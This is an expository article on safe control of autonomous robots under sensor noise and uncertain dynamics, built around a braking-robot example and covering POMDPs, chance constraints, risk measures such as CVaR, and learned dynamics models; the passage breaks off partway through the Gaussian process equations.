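# Safe control of autonomous agents under sensor noise and uncertain dynamics

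## What makes control hard when sensors are noisy and the model is uncertain?

An autonomous agent is a machine that senses its surroundings and chooses its actions without a person directing each one. Delivery drones, self-driving cars and many robot arms are examples. Control here means choosing those actions, such as how hard to brake or how much force to apply to a joint.

Control is hard because the agent's sensors give inaccurate and incomplete readings, and its dynamics model, which predicts the results of its actions, is only roughly right. *Safe Learning in Robotics* (Brunke, Greeff and colleagues, 2021) gives the example of a robot whose payload has an unknown mass distribution, and adds that other agents nearby may have plans the robot cannot know. Each problem would matter less without the other. An agent could use a perfect model to predict what was happening during a stretch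 of bad readings. If only the model were flawed, the agent could use its sensors to correct the model's mistakes as they appeared, but the correction might still come too late, as when a driver discovers ice by braking on it.

### The problem in two equations

Schoellig, Müller and colleagues (2026), in *A Decade of Learning-Based Control*, state the general problem as a pair of equations, which in words are:

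next state = f(state, action, process noise)

observation = h(state, measurement noise)

*Principles of Robot Autonomy* (Gammelli, Lorenzetti and colleagues, 2026) defines a system's state as a minimal set of variables that, together with the future inputs, determines the system's future regardless of its past. Which variables the state must include depends on the task. Position, orientation and velocity may be enough for a car navigating a city, while a racing car's model must also include the tyres and suspension.

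The function f describes the dynamics. Process noise represents disturbances to the state that the model treats as random, such as gusts or bumps in the floor. The function h describes how the sensors turn a state into an observation. The observation usually omits part of the state. For example, a satellite receiver may give a robot's position but not its heading. The observation also contains random error, called measurement noise.

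Much of the field divides by whether it describes noise with a probability distribution or only with a bound that the noise never exceeds. A distribution leads to guarantees such as "fails in fewer than one run in a thousand", while a bound leads to guarantees that hold in every run, provided the bound is correct. The designer doesn't know the true f in either case. Brunke and colleagues write f as the sum of a nominal part, which comes from prior knowledge, and an unknown part to be learned from data.

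### A robot braking before a wall

A robot drives towards a wall at 2 m/s. Its state consists of its distance d from the wall and its speed v. Its range sensor returns d plus a Gaussian (bell-curve) error with a standard deviation of 0.2 m, so about two readings in three fall within 0.2 m of the true distance, and about one in 44 overestimates it by more than 0.4 m. The brakes nominally slow the robot by 4 m/s², but the actual deceleration can be anywhere from 3 to 5 m/s², depending on the floor. To keep the arithmetic short, we assume that the robot measures its speed exactly and that the brakes act immediately and steadily.

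When the robot brakes with deceleration a for a time step Δt, v falls by aΔt and d shrinks by vΔt − ½a(Δt)². Adding up the steps until the robot stops gives a stopping distance of v²/(2a). At 2 m/s, the robot needs 2²/(2 × 4) = 0.50 m to stop at the nominal deceleration of 4 m/s², and 2²/(2 × 3) = 0.67 m on the worst floor, where the deceleration is 3 m/s².

The robot's policy, which control engineers call a controller, is the rule it uses to decide when to brake. The simplest kind, an open-loop controller, fixes the actions in advance. Starting 10 m from the wall, the robot could drive for 4.75 s and then brake, and on the nominal floor it would stop exactly at the wall. But if its speed is really 2.1 m/s, it will have covered 9.975 m when it starts braking, leaving 2.5 cm to stop.

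A feedback policy uses sensor readings as it acts. If the robot brakes when its range reading falls to a chosen threshold, a 5% error in the predicted speed adds about 5 cm to its stopping distance. This is why practical controllers nearly always use feedback. But feedback also lets measurement noise affect the robot's actions, and a reading of 0.50 m can easily come from a wall 0.30 m away. Gammelli and colleagues describe the same problem in classical controllers that correct in proportion to the error. Raising the gain (the strength of the correction) makes the controller respond faster, but a very high gain also amplifies the noise and can make the machine oscillate.

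To choose a threshold, the designer has to specify an objective and any constraints. The objective is a quantity to minimize or maximize, such as trip time. A constraint is a condition that must hold, here that d never reaches zero while the robot is moving at speed. The table shows the outcome for three thresholds on three floors, assuming the reading that triggers the brakes is exact.

| Deceleration on the floor | Stopping distance | Brakes at 0.50 m | Brakes at 0.67 m | Brakes at 1.07 m |
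|---|---|---|---|---|
| 3 m/s² | 0.67 m | hits the wall at 1.0 m/s | stops at the wall | stops 0.40 m short |
| 4 m/s² | 0.50 m | stops at the wall | stops 0.17 m short | stops 0.57 m short |
| 5 m/s² | 0.40 m | stops 0.10 m short | stops 0.27 m short | stops 0.67 m short |

The threshold of 0.67 m covers the worst floor but leaves no margin for sensor error. The threshold of 1.07 m adds 0.40 m, two standard deviations of the sensor error. Braking early is safe but slow. If the robot has work to do at the wall and must close the remaining gap at 0.1 m/s, the most cautious threshold adds 5.7 s to each trip on the nominal floor. The robot loses this time on every trip to guard against a slippery floor and a bad reading occurring together, which may seldom happen. This is called conservatism, the loss of performance when a method forbids actions that would have been safe.

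Thom Badings and Nils Jansen show the same tension with a simulated delivery drone in AIhub's *Developing safe controllers for autonomous systems under uncertainty* (2022). Their controller sends the drone along a short, narrow path past the obstacles when turbulence is weak, and the longer way around them when turbulence is strong.

### Hidden states and beliefs

The standard model of repeated choice under uncertainty is the Markov decision process, or MDP. It consists of a set of states, a set of actions, a transition function and a reward function that scores each step. The transition function gives P(next state | state, action), the probability of each next state, so it carries the same information as f and the distribution of the process noise together. "Markov" refers to the assumption that this probability depends only on the present state and action, not on earlier history. The agent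 looks for the policy with the largest expected value of r₀ + γr₁ + γ²r₂ + …, where rₜ is the reward at step t and γ is the discount factor, a number up to 1. Values of γ below 1 make later rewards count for less.

A crash enters this sum only as a large negative reward, and someone has to choose how large. If a crash counts as much as 1,000 seconds of delay, then saving 5.7 s justifies up to 0.57 percentage points of extra crash risk. Designers who reject this trade-off keep safety out of the reward and impose it as a constraint.

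An MDP models uncertainty about what an action will do but assumes that the agent knows the current state. *Planning and acting in partially observable stochastic domains* (Kaelbling, Littman and Cassandra, 1998) describes such an agent as having "complete and perfect perceptual abilities". The partially observable Markov decision process (POMDP) drops this assumption by adding a set of observations and a function that gives the probability of each observation in each state. This function represents h and its measurement noise.

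Kaelbling and colleagues motivate the POMDP with a robot in an office building that sometimes overshoots its turns and sometimes mistakes a T-junction for an L-junction. If the robot chose its actions from the latest observation alone, it would do the same thing in every corridor that looks the same, so it needs a memory. The belief, which is the probability distribution over states given all observations and actions so far, is a sufficient memory. If the robot has computed its belief correctly, the rest of its history gives no further information about where it is.

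Their small example has four cells in a row. The robot recognises the third cell, the goal, when it arrives, but the other three look identical, and it starts with a probability of one third on each of them. A move east succeeds with probability 0.9 and otherwise takes the robot west, unless a wall blocks it, in which case it stays put. If the robot moves east once and does not see the goal, its belief is 0.10, 0.45 and 0.45 for cells one, two and four. After a second such move, the belief is 0.10, 0.16 and 0.74. The robot is now fairly sure that it is at the eastern end, although it has observed only that it is not at the goal, because a move east from cell two would probably have reached the goal.

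A belief also gives the agent a reason to take actions that reduce its uncertainty. *Partially Observable Markov Decision Processes in Robotics* (Lauri, Hsu and Pajarinen, 2022) gives the example of a self-driving car at a junction without signals, which may have to slow down to find out what pedestrians and other drivers intend, and may get through sooner as a result.

Finding a good policy is now much harder, because the policy maps beliefs to actions and even two states allow infinitely many beliefs. Badings, Simão and colleagues (2023), in *Decision-making under uncertainty*, explain that an algorithm can find the best policy for expected reward in an MDP in polynomial time, but that for POMDPs with no limit on the number of steps the problem is undecidable, which means that no algorithm can solve every case. Lauri and colleagues recommend exact methods that compute the whole policy in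 advance only for problems of up to a few dozen states, so robots use approximate methods.

### Noise, ignorance and faults

A POMDP assumes its probabilities are known, but in practice they are estimates, and Badings and colleagues point out that the best policy is usually very sensitive to small changes in them. They distinguish two kinds of uncertainty. Aleatoric uncertainty comes from real randomness. For example, a car that applies the same force will not reach exactly the same speed each time. Epistemic uncertainty comes from lack of knowledge, as when an engineer knows only that a car's mass lies between 950 and 1,050 kg. Weighing the car reduces the epistemic uncertainty, but no realistic amount of data removes the aleatoric uncertainty.

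The braking robot faces both aleatoric and epistemic uncertainty. The scatter in its range readings is aleatoric. More readings improve its estimate of where the wall is, but each new reading will still scatter by 0.2 m. The uncertainty about how quickly it can brake on the floor is epistemic if the floor is the same throughout, and one test stop could resolve it. For example, a stop from 2 m/s that takes 0.60 m implies a deceleration of 2²/(2 × 0.60) = 3.3 m/s².

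Whether uncertainty counts as aleatoric or epistemic depends on how one models the situation. *Optimal sequential decision making with probabilistic digital twins* (2021) illustrates this with a coin flip, whose outcome can naturally be called aleatoric but also involves epistemic uncertainty if nobody knows the coin's bias. Likewise, if the grip changed at random from one metre of floor to the next, the same range of 3 to 5 m/s² would describe aleatoric uncertainty, and a test stop would reveal little about the next stop.

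People disagree about whether to represent ignorance with a probability distribution. Badings and colleagues see no logical justification for one when nothing is known about which masses are more likely, though they note that Bayesian methods do represent ignorance this way when likelihoods are available. With only the range from 3 to 5, the robot has to allow for 0.67 m. If its designer assumes that every value in the range is equally likely, the chance of needing more than 0.60 m is one in six, and the designer can weigh that risk against the time saved, although the figure depends on the assumption. Benyamine, Grand-Clément and colleagues (2026) take a middle course in *Dynamic Programming for Epistemic Uncertainty in Markov Decision Processes*. They treat the unknown transition probabilities as random but judge a policy by a risk measure, which can give bad outcomes more weight than an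 average does.

A sensor fault differs from both kinds of uncertainty. *Exteroceptive Sensor Faults in Autonomous Vehicles* (Possenti, Cianca and colleagues, 2026) sets out three terms from ISO 26262, the functional-safety standard for road vehicles. A fault is an abnormal condition that can make a component fail, an error is a discrepancy between a measured value and the correct one, and a failure is the end of the intended behaviour. A damaged laser in the robot's range sensor would be a fault, the wrong distance it reports would be an error, and the robot no longer braking would be a failure. The paper sorts the causes into hardware, environment, calibration, software and combinations of these.

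The model accounts for ordinary noise, whose size the designer specified, but not for sensor faults. *UAV-SEAD* (2026), a paper on a dataset of drone anomalies, describes two faults that are particularly hard to handle: a "stuck" sensor, whose output stays constant even when the state changes, and "drift", a gradual departure from the true value. Suppose the robot's range sensor sticks at 3.0 m. When the wall is 0.50 m away, the reading is wrong by 2.5 m, or 12.5 standard deviations, an error with almost zero probability under the Gaussian model. Averaging more readings doesn't reduce this error, but it lowers the robot's estimate of its uncertainty.

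The border between noise and faults is not sharp. Gammelli and colleagues describe a sonar whose timing noise is plausibly Gaussian until it meets materials that reflect sound coherently. It then tends to overestimate distances, and an accurate error distribution would be lopsided with two peaks. The sensor is not broken, but a robot that relies on its distance readings to brake may brake too late. Possenti and colleagues count external disturbances, such as fog and rain, as faults only in a broad sense. These disturbances fall under a second standard, ISO 21448, which covers hazards from systems that work as built but are still not good enough.

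### Where the ideas come from

The mathematics of hidden states began in control theory. *Optimal Control of Markov Processes with Incomplete State Information I* (Åström, 1965) described the general framework for a discrete set of states. Operations researchers then extended it. *The Optimal Control of Partially Observable Markov Processes over a Finite Horizon* (Smallwood and Sondik, 1973) used the example of machine maintenance, where the controller sees outputs that are only probabilistically related to the machine's internal state. It proved that with finitely many decisions left, the optimal payoff is a piecewise-linear, convex function of the state probabilities, and it outlined an algorithm that exploits this shape. Kaelbling and colleagues brought these techniques into artificial intelligence in the 1990s, and roboticists have since applied them to driving, grasping and search.

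Control theory had methods for handling an imperfect model. They started from a given model and proved what a controller would do under stated conditions. Reinforcement learning, in which an agent improves its policy by trial and error, started from data and adapted readily to new settings, but it offered few formal guarantees. Brunke and colleagues reported in 2021 that the literature on safe reinforcement learning had grown from tens of publications to over a thousand in a few years.

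Researchers in control and reinforcement learning had reason to work together. Fast parallel simulation let reinforcement learning handle machines too complex for older methods, but as Schoellig and colleagues observe, purely data-driven models often have difficulty meeting strict safety requirements and may need more data than a real machine can supply. Since 2016, the IEEE Conference on Decision and Control, a main meeting of control researchers, has hosted 30 sessions on learning-based control, with 182 papers from more than 100 institutions. Control engineers had long estimated unknown parameters from measurements, but the new learned models are larger and more opaque, which makes it harder to verify how a machine that relies on them will behave.

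## What does it mean to be safe when failure cannot be ruled out?

To verify that a machine is safe, an engineer needs a definition of "safe", and the obvious one, that the machine never fails, is often impossible to meet. *Risk-Aware Robotics* (Akella, Dixit and colleagues, 2024) describes a rescue robot choosing a route through rubble. If the robot plans for the worst case, it may find no acceptable route, but if it plans for the average case, it may take a route that ends the mission. Several formal definitions of safety lie between these extremes, and a controller that is safe under one may be unsafe under another.

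### Safe under every allowed disturbance

The strictest definition requires the system to stay in an invariant set, which is a set of states that the controller can keep it in despite any disturbance within a stated range. For the braking robot, one such set consists of all states in which d is at least v²/6, the stopping distance on the worst floor. When the robot brakes with deceleration a, d shrinks at the rate v and v²/6 shrinks at the rate va/3. Because a is at least 3, v²/6 shrinks at least as fast as d, so the robot stays in the set until it stops.

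This definition permits near misses. A robot that stops 1 mm from the wall on every trip is safe by this standard, though a rule that penalizes closeness could forbid it. But the definition forbids any action that could lead out of the set under some allowed disturbance, however improbable. Heck, Macák and colleagues (2026) point out in *Shields to Guarantee Probabilistic Safety in MDPs* that a rule with no tolerance for risk may block most of an agent's actions.

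It also needs a bound on the disturbances, but the Gaussian error of the robot's range sensor is unbounded. Mestres, Werner and colleagues (2025) write in *Probabilistic Control Barrier Functions* that under unbounded disturbances the system will leave the safe set at some time with probability 1, whatever the controller does. For example, if every step has at least a fixed probability p > 0 of failure, the chance of surviving M steps is at most (1 − p)^M, which shrinks towards zero as M grows. They therefore define safety as staying in the safe set for a limited number of steps with a stated probability.

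### Risk per decision and risk per mission

A chance constraint requires the probability of failure to stay below a chosen level. Vahs, Verhagen and Tumova (2026) warn in *Safety-critical Control Under Partial Observability* against confusing a level for each moment with one for the whole mission.

Suppose a mission consists of 100 trips to the wall on the worst floor, and on each trip the robot uses one new range reading to decide when to brake. Adding a margin of 0.47 m (2.33 standard deviations of the sensor error) to the stopping distance of 0.67 m limits the risk to 1% per trip. If the errors are independent, the probability that all 100 stops succeed is 0.99¹⁰⁰, or 37%. A 1% limit on each decision therefore allows a 63% chance that the mission fails.

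To limit the risk of the whole mission, the designer has to work back to a risk per decision. The simplest way is the union bound:

P(failure at any step) ≤ P(failure at step 1) + … + P(failure at step M)

*A Survey of Constraint Formulations in Safe Reinforcement Learning* (Wachi, Shen and Sui, 2024) uses Boole's inequality, P(A or B) ≤ P(A) + P(B), to prove that a mission of M steps stays within its allowed risk if the risk at each step is at most the allowed risk divided by M. The sum counts a mission with two failures twice, so it can overestimate the mission risk but never underestimate it. The bound holds however the failures depend on one another.

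The product rule starts from the fact that the chance of a safe mission equals the chance that step 1 is safe, times the chance that step 2 is safe given that step 1 was, and so on. If each of these factors is at least 1 − δ, the mission is safe with probability at least (1 − δ)^M. Setting this equal to 1 − mission risk and solving for δ gives

per-step risk = 1 − (1 − mission risk)^(1/M)

Mestres and colleagues derive the rule this way. It doesn't require independent steps, but the risk must stay below δ after every safe history, and not merely on average over histories. If the steps are independent and equally risky, the formula is exact. (The version in Vahs and colleagues contains a misprint, 1 − (mission risk)^(1/M). For a mission risk of 1% it would allow 4.5% per step, and the mission would be safe 1% of the time.)

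For a mission risk of 1% over 100 decisions, the union bound allows 0.01% per decision and the product rule allows 0.01005%, so the choice between them hardly matters. Either way, the robot's sensor margin rises from 0.47 m to 0.74 m (3.72 standard deviations), which adds 2.8 s of creeping to each trip.

The shape of the error distribution matters far more. An engineer would need tens of thousands of readings to check that errors beyond 3.72 standard deviations are as rare as a Gaussian distribution predicts. Mestres and colleagues also give a condition, based on Cantelli's inequality, that uses only the mean and variance. For the range sensor, it requires a margin of 2.0 m for a 1% risk and 20 m for a 0.01% risk. The 0.74 m margin is small mostly because it assumes Gaussian errors.

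The risk over a whole mission also depends on whether failures on different trips are independent. If the robot's sensor had one unknown offset that stayed the same on all 100 trips, the robot would fail on every trip or on none, and a 1% risk per trip would also be a 1% risk per mission. Paiola, Grioli and Bicchi (2023) give physical examples of both cases in *On The Evaluation of Collision Probability along a Path*. Independence suits falling debris, which can strike at any moment regardless of what happened before, but not a fixed pillar whose position is uncertain, because passing the pillar once gives the robot information about where it is.

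In the pillar example, the estimated risk also depends on how finely the planner divides the path. If it checks ten times as many points, the union bound grows about tenfold and the independence formula gives a collision probability close to one, although the path has not changed. Janson, Schmerling and Pavone (2015), in *Monte Carlo Motion Planning for Robot Trajectory Optimization Under Uncertainty*, found that such estimates can be wrong by large multiples even in simple examples. *Real-Time Stochastic Kinodynamic Motion Planning via Multiobjective Search on GPUs* (2016) notes that these formulas ignore collisions between the checked points, so they may also underestimate the risk, and a coarser division does not guarantee a cautious estimate.

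Simulating many complete runs and counting the crashes avoids both errors, but *Evaluating Trajectory Collision Probability through Adaptive Importance Sampling for Safe Motion Planning* (2016) notes that risks of 1% or less may require a very large number of runs. Janson and colleagues give a formula by which the relative error is about 1/√(mp) for m runs and a true risk p. Estimating a 1% risk to within a tenth of its value therefore takes about 10,000 runs, and a 0.01% risk takes a million. To reduce this number, they use importance sampling, which simulates from a distribution that makes crashes common and then weights each crash by its true likelihood divided by its likelihood under that distribution.

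A limit on mission risk lets an agent take all the permitted risk in one step, which equal limits per step forbid. Under a 1% limit, for example, a robot could accept a 1% chance of failure at a narrow gap and take no risk elsewhere. But this freedom makes the limit hard to enforce locally, as Heck and colleagues prove with a small example. An agent arrives in one of two states with equal probability, and each state has a safe action and a fatal one. If the limit is 50%, a policy may choose the fatal action in either state but not in both. A monitor that observes only the current state must forbid the fatal action in at least one of them, so it rejects a policy that meets the limit.

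### Limits on expected cost

A constrained Markov decision process adds a safety cost and a budget to the ordinary MDP. The agent maximizes its expected total reward while keeping its expected total cost within the budget. Wachi and colleagues call this one of the most popular formulations in safe reinforcement learning, partly because cost has the same mathematical form as reward.

If every step in an unsafe state costs 1 and every other step costs 0, the expected undiscounted cost of a mission is the sum in the union bound. Keeping that cost within a budget of 0.01 therefore keeps the mission risk at or below 1%. A robot can meet the 1% limit and still exceed the budget. If it hits the wall in only 1% of missions, but ten times in each of those, its expected cost is 0.1, which is ten times the budget.

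When the cost measures harm, a constraint on expected cost permits frequent small failures. A budget of one dollar of expected damage per trip allows a one-dollar scratch on every trip, which a constraint limiting the probability of contact to 1% would forbid. The budget also allows a 10,000-dollar crash once in 10,000 trips, and many owners would not consider the two equivalent.

A stricter variant requires the total cost of every run, not just the average, to stay within the budget. Wachi and colleagues show how to turn this into a rule for each step, where the agent tracks its remaining budget and may take only actions whose cost fits within it. They observe that such requirements usually increase safety and reduce reward.

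### Limits on the worst outcomes

A chance constraint counts all failures equally, however severe they are. With the 0.47 m margin, a reading that is 0.55 m too long makes the robot hit the wall at about 0.7 m/s, and one that is 0.80 m too long makes it hit at 1.4 m/s, but each collision counts as one failure.

Risk measures from finance take severity into account. The value at risk (VaR) with tail share β is the cost that the outcome exceeds with probability at most β. Conditional value at risk (CVaR) is the average cost over the worst β of outcomes. Akella and colleagues give it as

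CVaR(X) = the minimum over z of z + E[max(X − z, 0)]/β

where X is the random cost and the minimum occurs at z = VaR. Some authors label the same quantity by its confidence level, 1 − β, so a 5% tail and a 95% level mean the same thing.

If the robot's cost is the distance it needs to stop minus the distance it has, requiring the average of the worst 1% of costs to be at most zero raises the margin from 0.47 m to 0.53 m and lowers the risk per stop to 0.38%. Enwerem, Baras and Belta (2026) prove the general result in *Risk-Constrained Belief-Space Optimization for Safe Control under Latent Uncertainty*. VaR is never larger than CVaR, so if CVaR is at most zero, VaR is too, and the probability of failure is at most β. A CVaR limit of zero is therefore at least as strict as the matching chance constraint, but a limit above zero permits some behavior that the chance constraint forbids. For example,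 limiting the average of the worst 1% of impact speeds to 0.3 m/s would allow the robot to touch the wall at 0.1 m/s on every trip.

Majumdar and Pavone (2017), in *How Should a Robot Assess Risk?*, propose six axioms for choosing between risk measures. The first four define what finance calls a coherent measure:

- Monotonicity: if one option costs at least as much as another in every outcome, it is at least as risky.
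- Translation invariance: adding a certain cost of c adds c to the risk.
- Positive homogeneity: doubling every cost doubles the risk.
- Subadditivity: the risk of two costs together is at most the sum of their separate risks.
- Comonotone additivity: if two costs always rise and fall together, their risks simply add.
- Law invariance: only the probabilities of the costs matter, not which events cause them.

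| Risk measure | Coherent? | Axioms it fails |
|---|---|---|
| Expected cost | yes | none |
| Worst case | yes | none |
| CVaR | yes | none |
| Semi-deviation (mean plus a penalty for outcomes above it) | yes | comonotone additivity |
| VaR | no | subadditivity |
| Entropic risk (exponential weight on high costs) | no | homogeneity, subadditivity, comonotone additivity |
| Mean plus variance | no | monotonicity, homogeneity, subadditivity, comonotone additivity |

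(Majumdar and Pavone also list translation invariance as a failure of mean plus variance. But adding a constant raises the mean by that constant and leaves the variance alone, so the measure satisfies it.)

The failures have practical consequences. In one of their examples, a controller has a cost of 1, 2, 3 or 4 with equal probability, and a second has a cost of 2, 2, 3 or 4 in the same four situations. The second is never better, but mean plus variance rates it as less risky, at 3.44 against 3.75, because its costs vary less. In another example, one controller has costs of 1, 2 and 3 with probabilities 0.4, 0.4 and 0.2, and the other has costs of 1, 1.99 and ten billion with the same probabilities. VaR with a 30% tail is 2 for the first and 1.99 for the second, so it favors the controller that risks catastrophe, while CVaR does not. VaR can also violate subadditivity when risks are combined.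 Two independent robots that each crash with probability 0.8% both have a VaR of zero at the 1% level, but the chance that at least one crashes is 1.6%, so the pair's VaR is the cost of a crash, which exceeds the sum of the individual VaRs.

The axioms are open to dispute. Majumdar and Pavone concede that the two about adding risks make little sense for, say, a humanoid's posture and gaze, which the robot cannot control as separate tasks. CVaR can also give inconsistent judgments when decisions unfold over time. Suppose a robot will enter one of two corridors with equal probability. In one, the possible costs are 10, −10 and −10, equally likely, and in the other the cost is always 0. The CVaR over the worst two thirds of outcomes is 0 in each corridor, but 2.5 before the robot knows which one it will enter. A limit of zero would therefore reject a plan that is certain to meet that limit one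 step later. Applying the risk measure afresh at every step removes the inconsistency, but the resulting number is hard to interpret.

Coherent risk measures offer some protection against a wrong model, because each equals the highest expected cost over some set of probability distributions. For CVaR with a 1% tail, the set contains every distribution that makes no outcome more than 100 times as likely as the model does. That covers a moderately misjudged sensor but not a broken one. The model gives the error from a stuck range sensor almost zero probability, and multiplying that probability by 100 still leaves it close to zero.

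### Requirements about the order of events

Some requirements concern the order of events as well as which states are bad. Temporal logic is a formal language for writing such requirements, with operators such as "always", "eventually" and "until". An engineer might require that the robot never hits the wall, that it stays out of the loading bay until it receives clearance, and that it eventually reaches its charger, all with probability at least 99%.

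A fixed set of safe positions cannot express the rule about clearance, because it must either always include the loading bay or always exclude it. The temporal requirement permits entry at the right time. It also rules out a robot that stays parked in a corner forever, which every definition based only on avoiding harm accepts. The simplest temporal requirement, which Heck and colleagues study, limits the probability of ever reaching a bad state. Unlike a mission-long chance constraint, it sets no time limit, so it can be met only if the risk per step eventually falls toward zero.

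### Trading safety against performance

Once safety is quantified, the designer has to decide how it ranks against speed. A weighted sum expresses both in the same unit. If each metre of margin adds 10 s of creeping, the braking robot can choose the margin m that minimizes 10m + W × P(crash), where W is the delay in seconds that the designer considers as bad as one crash. At the best margin, one more centimetre adds 0.1 s of creeping and lowers W × P(crash) by the same amount. The table gives the W that would lead to each margin on the worst floor.

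| Rule for each stop | Margin | Risk per stop | Chance that 100 stops succeed | Matching W |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Risk of at most 1% | 0.47 m | 1% | 37% | 75 s |
| CVaR (1% tail) at most zero | 0.53 m | 0.38% | 68% | 175 s |
| Weighted sum with W = 1,000 s | 0.65 m | 0.06% | 94% | 1,000 s |
| Mission risk of at most 1% | 0.74 m | 0.01% | 99% | 5,050 s |

So a designer who accepts a 1% risk per stop behaves as if a crash were no worse than 75 seconds of delay, though few would say so openly. The best argument for weights is that choosing them forces someone to state how bad a crash is compared with delay. In practice, though, designers often adjust weights until the behaviour looks right, which Majumdar and Pavone call "cost function hacking". A weight chosen for one floor or sensor also gives a different risk on another.

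With a constraint, the designer chooses the risk limit, and an algorithm finds the multiplier on cost that meets it. Wachi and colleagues give the identity that the value of reward plus λ times cost equals the value of the reward plus λ times the value of the cost. The algorithm can therefore use an ordinary method to maximize reward minus a multiplier times cost, raising the multiplier while the constraint is violated and lowering it when there is slack. The limit keeps its meaning when the floor or the sensor changes. But the agent gets no credit for being safer than required, and the problem may have no solution.

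The guarantee also holds only if the algorithm satisfies the constraint. Enwerem and colleagues simulated a robot arm placing an object in a crowded slot whose position was uncertain. Their controller succeeded in 82% of trials with no contact violations when it was highly risk-averse, compared with 55% when it was risk-neutral and 50% for a chance-constrained controller. The chance-constrained controller planned with a single estimate of the slot's position, so its lower score doesn't show that CVaR is better than chance constraints. To run in real time, their own controller replaced the hard limit with a fixed penalty and used a finite number of samples, so their safety proof doesn't cover the version they tested.

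Under strict priority, the agent first minimizes risk and considers performance only to break ties. This suits cases where no gain could justify the harm and some useful action is free of risk. With Gaussian noise, every extra centimetre of distance from the wall lowers the risk a little, so there are no ties to break and the robot never approaches the wall. A common compromise is to give priority to keeping risk within a limit instead of minimizing it, using a safety filter that overrides the other controllers. Vahs and colleagues build such a system and acknowledge that the filter can leave the robot stuck when the action it needs to take to locate itself leads towards danger.

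None of these methods determines what level of risk is acceptable, and the control papers leave that choice to the user. Majumdar and Pavone imagine a Robot Certification Agency that demands a deposit large enough to cover a robot's potential costs, which would make the choice of risk measure a public rule. They cite a precedent in banking, where the Basel Committee replaced VaR with CVaR in its 2014 guidelines on market risk. They also suggest learning which risk measure to use from how people judge risk in the same task, although those people may not be the ones the robot could hit. Whoever sets the level needs to know how often the robots will run. At a mission risk of 1%, a fleet of 1,000 robots that each run one mission a day will have about ten failures a day.

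## Where does the dynamics model come from, and how far can it be trusted?

A limit on the risk of hitting the wall is only as reliable as the dynamics model used to calculate it, because that risk depends on how quickly the robot slows down, which the model predicts. Engineers can derive the model from physics, fit it to recorded data, or start from physics and add a learned correction.

### Physics, data and corrections

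The stopping-distance formula v²/(2a) is a small expert-built model. Its form comes from Newton's laws, and the engineer only has to measure the deceleration a. The form holds at untested speeds, so the robot can calculate that doubling its speed quadruples its stopping distance.

A model fitted to data without physics must learn this pattern from examples. Suppose an engineer measures stopping distances of 0.03 m at 0.5 m/s and 0.125 m at 1 m/s, and draws a straight line through the two points. The line predicts 0.31 m at 2 m/s, but the robot needs 0.50 m. A neural network, a flexible function with many adjustable numbers, could fit the true curve, but only with data from fast stops.

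Most errors in expert-built models come from what the models leave out. The usual quadcopter model treats the drone as a rigid body and ignores air drag, gusts and the extra lift near the ground. Colombo, Beckers and Giribet (2026), in *Aggressiveness-Aware Learning-based Control of Quadrotor UAVs with Safety Guarantees*, note that engineers often compensate by raising the feedback gain, which makes the drone move more aggressively. The paper proposes learning the missing forces instead. In its altitude example, a constant unmodelled acceleration leaves the drone off its target height by that acceleration divided by the gain. An unmodelled acceleration of 1 m/s² and a gain of 10 s⁻² therefore give an error of 10 cm. If a learned correction removes 80% of the unmodelled acceleration, a gain of 2 s⁻² gives the same error.

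A model with a learned correction has the form

next state = physics(state, action) + correction(state, action)

To fit the correction, the engineer subtracts the physics prediction from each measured next state and trains a model on the differences, as in *Scalable Gaussian Process Regression via Deterministic Trigonometric Features* (2026). These differences are usually smaller and simpler than the full dynamics, so they take less data to learn.

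But a correction learned in one place may be wrong in another. *Tractable Stochastic Hybrid Model Predictive Control using Gaussian Processes for Repetitive Tasks* (D'Souza, Pant and Fischmeister, 2025) gives the example of a car that crosses asphalt, a wet surface and snow. The paper's controller keeps a separate correction for each surface and learns a map of where each one applies. In simulation, this improved performance up to threefold over repeated runs. That result assumes the training data included every surface the vehicle would meet.

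### What 20 brake tests show

An engineer makes 20 test stops with the braking robot. The decelerations have a mean of 4.0 m/s² and a standard deviation of 0.5 m/s². Linear regression models a quantity as a weighted sum of chosen functions, called basis functions, plus noise, and picks the weights that minimize the sum of the squared errors. Taking the mean is the simplest case, where the only basis function is the constant 1.

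The tests give two different intervals at 95% confidence:

average deceleration: 4.0 ± 2.09 × 0.5 × √(1/20), or 3.77 to 4.23 m/s²

next single stop: 4.0 ± 2.09 × 0.5 × √(1 + 1/20), or 2.93 to 5.07 m/s²

The factor 2.09 comes from Student's t-distribution, which accounts for the standard deviation being estimated from 20 tests. Under the square root, 1/20 represents epistemic uncertainty about the average, and 1 represents the aleatoric scatter of individual stops around it. With 2,000 tests and the same scatter, the first interval would shrink to 3.98–4.02, but the second would shrink only to 3.02–4.98.

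A safety margin should be based on the interval for the next stop, because the robot has to stop before the wall on every trip, not just on average. The table shows what happens when the robot brakes from 2 m/s, for several decelerations the designer might assume, ignoring sensor error.

| Assumed deceleration | Where it comes from | Distance allowed | Chance that the next stop needs more |
|---|---|---|---|
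| 4.00 m/s² | the mean | 0.50 m | 50% |
| 3.77 m/s² | low end of the interval for the average | 0.53 m | 33% |
| 2.93 m/s² | low end of the interval for the next stop | 0.68 m | 2.5% |
| 2.70 m/s² | 1% limit per stop | 0.74 m | 1% |
| 1.65 m/s² | 0.01% limit per stop | 1.21 m | 0.01% |

If a designer used the narrower interval by mistake, the robot would therefore crash on about one trip in three. The narrower interval would be correct only if the floor slowed the robot by the same amount every time and all the scatter in the test results came from the measuring instrument.

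These figures assume that the stops are independent, that their scatter follows a bell curve and that the next stop takes place under the same conditions as the tests. The last row depends heavily on the bell-curve assumption, as did the sensor margin for a 0.01% risk.

With more basis functions, such as speed and payload, the term 1/20 becomes a quantity that grows as the robot moves away from the tested conditions. But this quantity covers only uncertainty about the weights. If the true relationship is curved and the engineer has allowed only straight lines, the error bar doesn't account for the curvature. Schoellig and colleagues warn that Bayesian linear regression, which starts from a probability distribution over the weights, is also overconfident when the basis functions are wrong.

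### Gaussian processes

A Gaussian process (GP) spares the engineer from choosing basis functions. It is a probability distribution over whole functions, under which the values at any finite set of points follow a joint Gaussian distribution. The engineer chooses a kernel, which gives the covariance between the function's values at two points. A common choice is the squared-exponential kernel:

k(x, x′) = s² exp(−(x − x′)²/(2l²))

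Here s is the typical size of the function, and l is the length-scale, the distance over which its values stay similar. After N noisy measurements, the prediction at a new point x has

mean: μ(x) = c(x)ᵀ (K + σ²I)⁻¹ y

variance: v(x) = k(x, x) − c(x)ᵀ (K + σ²I)⁻¹ c(x)

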